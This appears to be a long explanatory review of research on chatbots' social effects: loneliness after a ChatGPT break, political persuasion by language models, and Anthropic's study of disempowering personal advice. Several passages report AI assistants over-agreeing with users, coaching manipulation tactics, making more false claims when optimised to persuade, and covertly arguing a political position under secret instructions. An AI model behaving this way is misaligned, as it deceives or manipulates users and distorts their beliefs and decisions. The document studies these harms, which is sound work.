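Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Any effect on their social lives would therefore come mostly from practical help rather than simulated friendship.

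The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to abstain for fourteen days and 319 to abstain for one. Each participant installed a browser extension, which blocked 36 AI services during the break and checked the participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The extension could not detect other assistants used on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had used any. Of those who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their break.

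The one-day break makes the comparison fairer. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a study that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for either six weeks or one. When everyone gives something up, everyone sees themselves as part of a study about giving it up, so participants find it harder to guess which answers the researchers hope for, and the control group has less reason to drop out.

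### Less loneliness, but no better mood

The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants differed from one another at the start.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Fourteen days minus one day | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
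| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, from daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Mood | no significant difference | |
| General well-being | no significant difference | |

The results favour displacement. If participants had been spending the time that AI saved them with friends, the break should have reduced their contact with other people, but it increased it. According to the paper's summary, the break significantly increased time spent socialising. This slightly overstates the result, because the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, the gap widened significantly from day to day, as we might expect if people take a while to start asking each other for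 things again.

The fourteen-day group did not work detectably longer to make up for the missing assistant. They may have got less done, but nobody measured what they produced, as The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out.

A tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect. Someone in the middle of the group would go from being lonelier than 50% of the others to being lonelier than about 46%. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and they cite an average of 0.27 for psychological interventions. These figures are only loosely comparable because they concern mood and similar outcomes rather than loneliness. A study of 625 people could easily miss an effect on mood as small as the one the Facebook experiment found with almost 20,000 participants. The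 null results in the table are therefore better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had personal conversations with chatbots for a month became lonelier than a control group and spent less time with friends and family.

### Why the break might have helped

Zhao and colleagues used a mediation analysis to examine whether the break reduced loneliness by changing people's social lives. This kind of analysis multiplies two estimates:

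indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the effect of the break on, for example, time spent socialising after one week, and *b* is how strongly that socialising predicts loneliness at the end, after adjusting for people's starting levels. The indirect effect was −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising (95% interval −0.057 to −0.001) and −0.054 through satisfaction with social interactions (−0.104 to −0.010). The two figures come from separate models and probably overlap, so it would be wrong to add them.

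The researchers rightly call this analysis exploratory. Random assignment justifies a causal reading of *a* but not of *b*, because nobody assigned participants to socialise. Someone who makes a friend at work in the first week will see more people and feel less lonely by the end, with or without ChatGPT. Being satisfied with one's social life is also so similar to not being lonely that the first can hardly explain the second.

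When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worsening or mixed effects. Some people used to ask relatives for recipes or brainstorm with colleagues. These cases fit the definition of harm from success well, because people with a worse assistant would have called someone instead.

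However, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. If the people who gave those answers accounted for the entire average drop of 0.10 standard deviations, their own loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. Perhaps many more asked other people for help without mentioning it. But 9.2% of the answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from using a device less, and 8.5% mentioned feeling more present or genuine in conversation. If time away from the screen explains the result, the quality of ChatGPT's answers matters less, and a break from any absorbing website might have reduced loneliness as much.

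One finding counts against the screen-time explanation. People who used AI for longer each day would have gained the most free time, yet daily use did not predict how much the break reduced loneliness (0.002, p = 0.965). The break did reduce loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (−0.109, p = 0.021). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. That would fit displacement, since someone who has gone to ChatGPT first since 2023 may no longer think to ask her colleagues. But nobody randomised account age either, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways.

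### How far to trust the result

The researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third of that size. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes smaller effects easier to detect, so the finding is possible, but small effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimates. If the p-value of 0.028 is two-sided, the 95% interval for loneliness runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01.

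Zhao and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that they changed the main analysis. They had preregistered a plan to compare the first survey with the last, but the published model uses all the surveys. They report that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. Someone who has gone without ChatGPT for two weeks can probably guess what the researchers hope to hear, even if the control group gave it up for a day. The lack of an effect on mood is mildly reassuring, because a person who wanted to please the researchers, or was glad to be paid, would probably have reported feeling happier too.

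Social media research gives a reason to worry about self-reports. Allcott and colleagues tracked people's phones and found that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. Earlier studies that relied on self-reports had not made this clear.

Money may have affected who stayed in the study. The bonus for abstaining was $80 for fourteen days and $5.71 for one, and 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day control group. The study understates the effect of the break if the loneliest controls left, and overstates it if those with the busiest social lives did. The statistical correction assumes that dropout did not depend on anything the researchers failed to measure.

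Two weeks after the break ended, 442 of the original 625 participants answered a follow-up survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016). This difference is larger than during the break, but the estimate is imprecise and comes from a different statistical model, so it is weak evidence that the benefit grew. The group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not reported at the end of the break.

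They also said they were spending much less time using AI, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT usage records that 326 people shared show no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes. The records are noisy and leave out other assistants. Even so, if people overstated how much they had cut down on AI, they may also have overstated how much their social lives had improved. The lasting drop in loneliness is also harder to explain if their AI use had returned to normal, unless some new habit, such as lunch with a colleague, continued after the break.

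Finally, the study could only include people who would give up AI for $40 a week. A lawyer who drafts contracts with ChatGPT all day would probably have refused, and without it she might have lost more work and gained less time with other people than the participants did. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and it would hardly have hoped for this result.

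### Fewer questions for colleagues and classmates

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether help from AI makes people less likely to ask each other for help. In the study, 248 office workers read short scenarios in which they had done a task with or without AI, then rated how much they would want a colleague's feedback. Ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale in the scenarios with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), and small and not significant when people were looking up facts or wanted reassurance.

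People were also 0.31 points less inclined to ask a colleague after using the assistant privately than after using it in a workspace that colleagues could see. Some said a shared record would save them from explaining the problem from scratch and would show that they had already tried to solve it. However, they were describing what they would do in imagined situations, and may behave differently with a real deadline.

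Anthropic (2025) surveyed and interviewed its own engineers and researchers and found that they were first asking Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Some senior employees may be grateful for fewer interruptions, but the junior employees may be losing a mentor.

The main counter-evidence comes from office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found that workers with access to Copilot attended slightly more online meetings, possibly because of training sessions on Copilot. But the number of meetings doesn't show whether workers asked colleagues fewer questions in person.

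Students who avoid AI may still be affected by their classmates' use of it. Students in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) described turning to AI instead of classmates, and in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) most computer science instructors reported changes in office-hours attendance, help forums or teamwork. Some students also avoided asking people for help because they were ashamed of using AI and afraid of being found out. When students asked a classmate, they often got a chatbot's output or a suggestion to ask the chatbot. An experiment that takes AI away from individual students can't undo this, because a student who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still has classmates who answer her questions by pasting in its replies.

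## Conversational AI that changes political opinions

Persuasion can be a chatbot's task, whereas loneliness and lost conversations are side effects of a chatbot doing something else. When a campaign uses a chatbot to argue for a policy, the chatbot works well to the extent that it changes people's opinions, whether or not the change harms anyone.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 19 language models could shift the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement from a politically balanced set of 707, exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average rating afterwards minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points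 therefore doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. In an earlier, smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

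### What made the models more persuasive

The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change to the model | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, openly available models | +2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
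| Training on successful persuasive conversations | +0.26, no reliable difference |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive among those the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, but the pattern was unclear among commercial models, which developers train differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. A developer's work after the initial training therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

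The reward model in the table works like a preference model, except that it predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the researchers generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so this level of persuasion is not limited to companies with huge computers.

Personalisation, a common public worry since the Cambridge Analytica affair, had little effect on persuasion, adding at most one point in any version tested. The researchers told models a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions trained them on details such as age and party.

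### More claims, and more false ones

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to moral values. Some of those other instructions worked less well than just asking the model to be persuasive. So Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

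These are correlations, since nobody randomised the number of claims, though a later experiment came closer to doing so. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The AI was still more persuasive, by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

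The researchers then limited an AI to roughly human length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Participants were randomly assigned to the limited or the unlimited AI, so the result is good evidence that the volume of output matters. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because participants also enjoyed the limited AI less and felt less understood by it.

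Telling a model to supply information does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models this instruction in an experiment with 12,988 people. It made little difference to three of them and reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17 to 13 percentage points.

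In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. Training them on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 5 points but did not reliably make them more persuasive.

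The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of 5 and 1.

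False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, false claims also added no persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes presumably runs short of accurate ones.

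### Argument or manipulation

The false claims are ordinary errors, and a developer could reduce them by making the model more accurate. A more accurate chatbot arguing for rent control might then give a tenant twenty true findings in favour and none against. A fact-checker would find no errors, and the tenant might feel she had learned a lot. If something has gone wrong in this conversation, it may be a case of AI causing harm by working well.

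Philosophers commonly distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The distinction matters in practice because some laws ban manipulation and some developers set safety thresholds for it. A rational persuader offers relevant reasons and lets the other person weigh them. A manipulator tries to avoid that weighing, for instance by playing on guilt or creating false urgency. Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong. Some say that it bypasses a person's reason, others that it hides the influence from her, and others that the manipulator doesn't care whether the reasons are any good.

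Chatbots that pile up facts seem fairly innocent of bypassing reason. They give people evidence, and they persuade more successfully than chatbots that tell stories. However, it is unclear how people use the evidence. In the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why the number of claims mattered. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing. Either way, people would be responding to reasons. But they may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a mistake. A chatbot instructed to defend rent control will produce its twenty findings whether or not rent control is a good idea, so the tenant cannot judge which side is right from the length of the list.

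Participants were also poor at filtering out false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The debaters' listeners had the same difficulty, and few people could do better in 15 minutes without looking anything up.

Hidden influence is easier to rule out, at least in the laboratory. Participants in the election experiments described below knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In ordinary use, a company could hide that the AI is meant to persuade.

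The charge of indifference to truth is harder to answer. A reward model that picks whichever reply is likely to change someone's opinion the most will pick true claims only when they are the most persuasive. Even if the model has no attitude to the truth, the person who trains it this way has decided that accuracy doesn't count.

The mechanism these experiments measured was mostly rational persuasion. The AI gave people reasons, and they responded to them, though not very critically. The effect also passes the rough check for harm from success, because a worse system, the slower and terser AI, changed people's opinions less.

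Whether the tenant has been harmed depends on what she would have thought after hearing both sides. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made roughly this comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. Those who got the favourable account were 0.17 standard deviations more positive about it afterwards, and the gap was still 0.10 after three weeks. Because both groups had discussed social media with a chatbot, the difference came from the slant. Calling that a harm also assumes that people's opinions are better when they rest on a balanced account. One reason to think so, which Argyle gives in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, is that the democratic ideal, in which people yield to the "unforced force of the better argument",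 works only if they can consider reliable information about many positions.

Much of the harm may also fall on people who never talk to the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both campaigns in an election have equally persuasive systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will generate arguments for. They also note that cheap advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

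### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it, and an AI model answered with evidence against it. Belief in the theories fell, and the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine similar trials, in which dialogues with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. According to another paper they cite, the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments matter more than any special trust in machines.

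This is a considerable benefit, because conspiracy theories have a reputation for resisting argument and few believers have a friend with the patience and knowledge to go through their evidence point by point. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the dialogues are not inherently safe. Their value also depends on the belief they target. One-sided evidence from an honest chatbot brings someone who thinks the moon landings were staged closer to the truth, but there may be no settled answer on rent control.

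A chatbot can also help people think without itself taking a side. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, reflective conversations with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was moderate (0.41 standard deviations) and did not shrink over two weeks.

### Votes, petitions and donations

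Opinions on single policies may be easier to move than votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments on real elections that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They ran another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and there the effect reached double digits.

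Science in Poland reports that in the American conversations about policy, the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and the one for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These effects are roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Conversations about the candidates' personalities were less persuasive. Factual claims were again associated with persuasion, and in every country the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick to the facts.

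Newer models still persuade people more than advertising does. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations with AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 14 for AI and 6 for the video, but the latter came from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked the screen. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the videos, which lasted no more than a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words.

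People also act on what chatbots tell them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition on an issue such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

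The argument that AI persuades by giving reasons explains changes in opinion much better than it explains actions. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign (16.2 points, against 23.7 for the best). Some of the more effective instructions for signing told the model to appeal to emotion or to the regret that people might feel later. Across the experimental conditions, effects on opinions had no detectable correlation with effects on signing. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. But opinions also changed mainly among people who did not support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

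Charities could benefit from persuasive AI. In the last experiment comparing AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had professional canvassers and an AI ask participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised 7p more per person and the AI raised 21p more.

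### How long the effects last

Most of the shift in opinion wears off gradually. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third remained. The longest follow-up was in the study with debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

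The follow-up also suggests that AI doesn't simply overwhelm people, because its effect lasted at least as well as that of the slower human persuaders. Long, rapid messages may leave a listener little time to think of objections, but psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to fade faster. People also weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for half a year.

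About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on whether people donated again.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Nearly all these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. Outside a study, someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday can ignore politics. Velez and colleagues therefore built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly chose one group and secretly instructed its assistant to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The instructions applied for eight weeks and told the assistant to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Another group used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

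The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have moved about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%. The covert campaign's effect on opinions is barely distinguishable from zero, and its estimated effect on votes is not distinguishable from zero.

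The assistant rarely got an opening. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page for everyone. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject, and it came up in just 3.4% of conversations. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who heard it:

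0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks apparently persuade much less than a sustained argument. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments, but did not change their minds more.

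Timing probably also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade, whereas many users of the covert assistant had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.10. This group was not chosen at random, so the figure is only suggestive.

Users of the covertly slanted assistant also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If a company made its assistant argue more forcefully, users would probably notice sooner. When the researchers scored sample replies with a preference model, covertly persuasive replies scored higher than openly persuasive ones to the same messages. Training on preference signals would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion, but it offers less protection against covert persuasion.

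These results are strong evidence that a company could not swing an election by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. They are weaker evidence about what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues told the assistant to hold back and did not train it to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

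Chatbots have the most opportunity to change political opinions when users bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote, but almost 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

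## Personal advice that users like and follow

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her boyfriend wants its opinion, and usually nobody has told the chatbot which answer to push. This differs from a campaign that uses a chatbot to argue for a policy it has already chosen. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a million randomly sampled conversations with Claude were requests for personal guidance.

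People may like advice because it is good or because it agrees with them, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations in which an assistant might be taking over a user's judgment, and checked how users rated them. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which gave the team access to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

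### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. "Values" here means lasting principles, not passing preferences. The definition concerns what happens to her, not which skills she keeps.

Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a user who is going through a difficult time and asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may end up with a false belief about the partner. If Claude advises the user to put self-protection before communication, its priorities may replace the user's. If Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged, the user has done something they might not have done alone.

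A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened. Claude hears one side of the story, the partner may really be manipulative, and most people don't explain their values before asking for help with a text message. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. A doctor could use this control to disempower the patient, but a good doctor uses it to make her well.

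A conversation can have high potential and still be a good one. If a user's partner hits them, and Claude calls this abuse and says to leave, the conversation contains a firm moral verdict and a prescribed decision, two of the things the researchers were looking for. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis, but their rates count sound and unsound verdicts together.

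### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations through Clio, an Anthropic tool. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were unlikely to involve distortion, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" but still makes the decision counts as mild, and one who hands over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe.

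Opus also described what the user and the assistant had done in each flagged conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers worked from these summaries, and the quotations in them are illustrative, not verbatim.

They compared the ratings with human labels on a test set, and over 95% fell within one level of the human rating. That is a forgiving standard on a four-level scale. This leniency matters most for the rarest category, because if Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of all the severe cases it reported. The screening also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture and warn against reading them as precise estimates.

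### Rare overall, common in talk about relationships

The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are approximate.

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Most conversations showed no potential for any of the three. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that if the rate for Claude applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

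The rates also differ widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. (Anthropic's summary gives 9.5% for relationships.) Software development, the subject of about 40% of conversations, had a rate below 1%. A developer who tests an assistant mainly on work tasks would therefore see very little of the problem.

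In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its suggestion with little or no change, then came back for the next line, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Its advice extended to steps for physical escalation and tactics for psychological manipulation.

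A strict developer would count the manipulation as an error, but the case is troubling even without it. An AI might write fifty warm, honest and well-judged messages for a shy man to send to a woman. He is delighted with every one, but she isn't getting to know him. He keeps coming back because the messages are good. If they had been clumsy, he would have gone back to writing his own. The scripts are therefore a fairly clear case of harm from success, provided that he would rather have been liked for himself.

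The summaries describe around 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. They frequently told Claude afterwards that they regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Overall, the researchers found signs of actual, not just potential, distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations and of beliefs in 0.048%. In the conversations with distorted beliefs, people had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. These figures probably understate the problem, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to reopen the chat and report it.

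Users asked for scripts and verdicts themselves; Claude seldom pushed them to. They rarely objected to what they got. When a conversation concerned users' beliefs, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what they already suspected, and it rarely made things up. These conversations tended to escalate because users built on each confirmation.

### More approval than average

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just that people enjoy talking about some topics more than others.

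The ratings in this comparison do not show whether users would have preferred a reply that left more of the thinking to them, because people choose when to leave a rating and they rate a whole conversation. Still, the result suggests that users seldom notice a problem, or seldom mind it.

Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated sample over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell why. New models came out around then, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. And as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people press the button to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

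Developers don't usually train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a type of model used to score replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a chance for the assistant to take over, for example by ruling on a moral question, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

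The test, called best-of-*N* sampling, takes *N* of these replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *N* gives the preference model more replies to choose from, which imitates stronger training. If the model gave lower scores to disempowering replies, their share among the winners should fall as *N* grows, but it changed little. A selector that always avoided such replies did far better on the same material, so acceptable alternatives were available, and whether a reply was disempowering made little difference to the preference model's scores.

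This result is milder than one would expect from users' thumbs ratings. The preference model did not strongly favour replies that take over the user's decisions, but training with it would do little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial, and the judging model's ratings were noisy enough to hide a weak preference in either direction. It sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

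### People may simply want to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the approval. One is that ratings capture what people want at the moment and miss what they will think later. The other is that people have a "robust human desire to defer" and would still be content next year to let the assistant decide.

Deference is often sensible. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and an adult may knowingly hand a decision to someone whose judgment she trusts more than her own. Under the definition, deference is disempowering only if it leaves her with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit her values. A man who hates writing and just wants a decent birthday message for his aunt loses nothing he cares about by having an AI write it.

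The ratings offer limited help in deciding between the explanations. Approval fell below average when a conversation showed signs that a user had actually acted against his values or adopted judgments that were not his. Anthropic treats this gap between users' reactions in the moment and afterward as a core part of the problem. But the signs that the researchers searched for often included expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The drop therefore confirms that some users regret deferring but gives little indication of how many.

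Later ratings are harder to rely on as a correction to earlier ones when users have adopted false beliefs. Users who had adopted a distorted belief and appeared to act on it still approved of the conversation at above-average rates. If a developer asked them again a month later, they would presumably still rate it positively.

### Three in four said they followed the advice

Transcripts don't show what users do after a conversation ends. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, contacted people again two to three weeks later. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and their 2,302 participants were a representative sample of people in the UK.

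Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers also randomly varied GPT-4o's safety instructions, how practical its suggestions were and whether it had personal details about the participant. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby figure suggests that many people will report following almost any suggestion, and that something as minor as trying a new recipe may count. The difference of 16 percentage points is more informative, though advice about a hobby and advice about a marriage differ in how easy they are to follow. Giving the chatbot personal details caused a small increase in the share who said they followed the advice,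 from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Participants did not become reliably more cautious as the stakes rose. Another model rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the advised actions were, and more than 60% of participants reported following advice even in the upper categories. But few of them had brought grave problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to stop a medicine.

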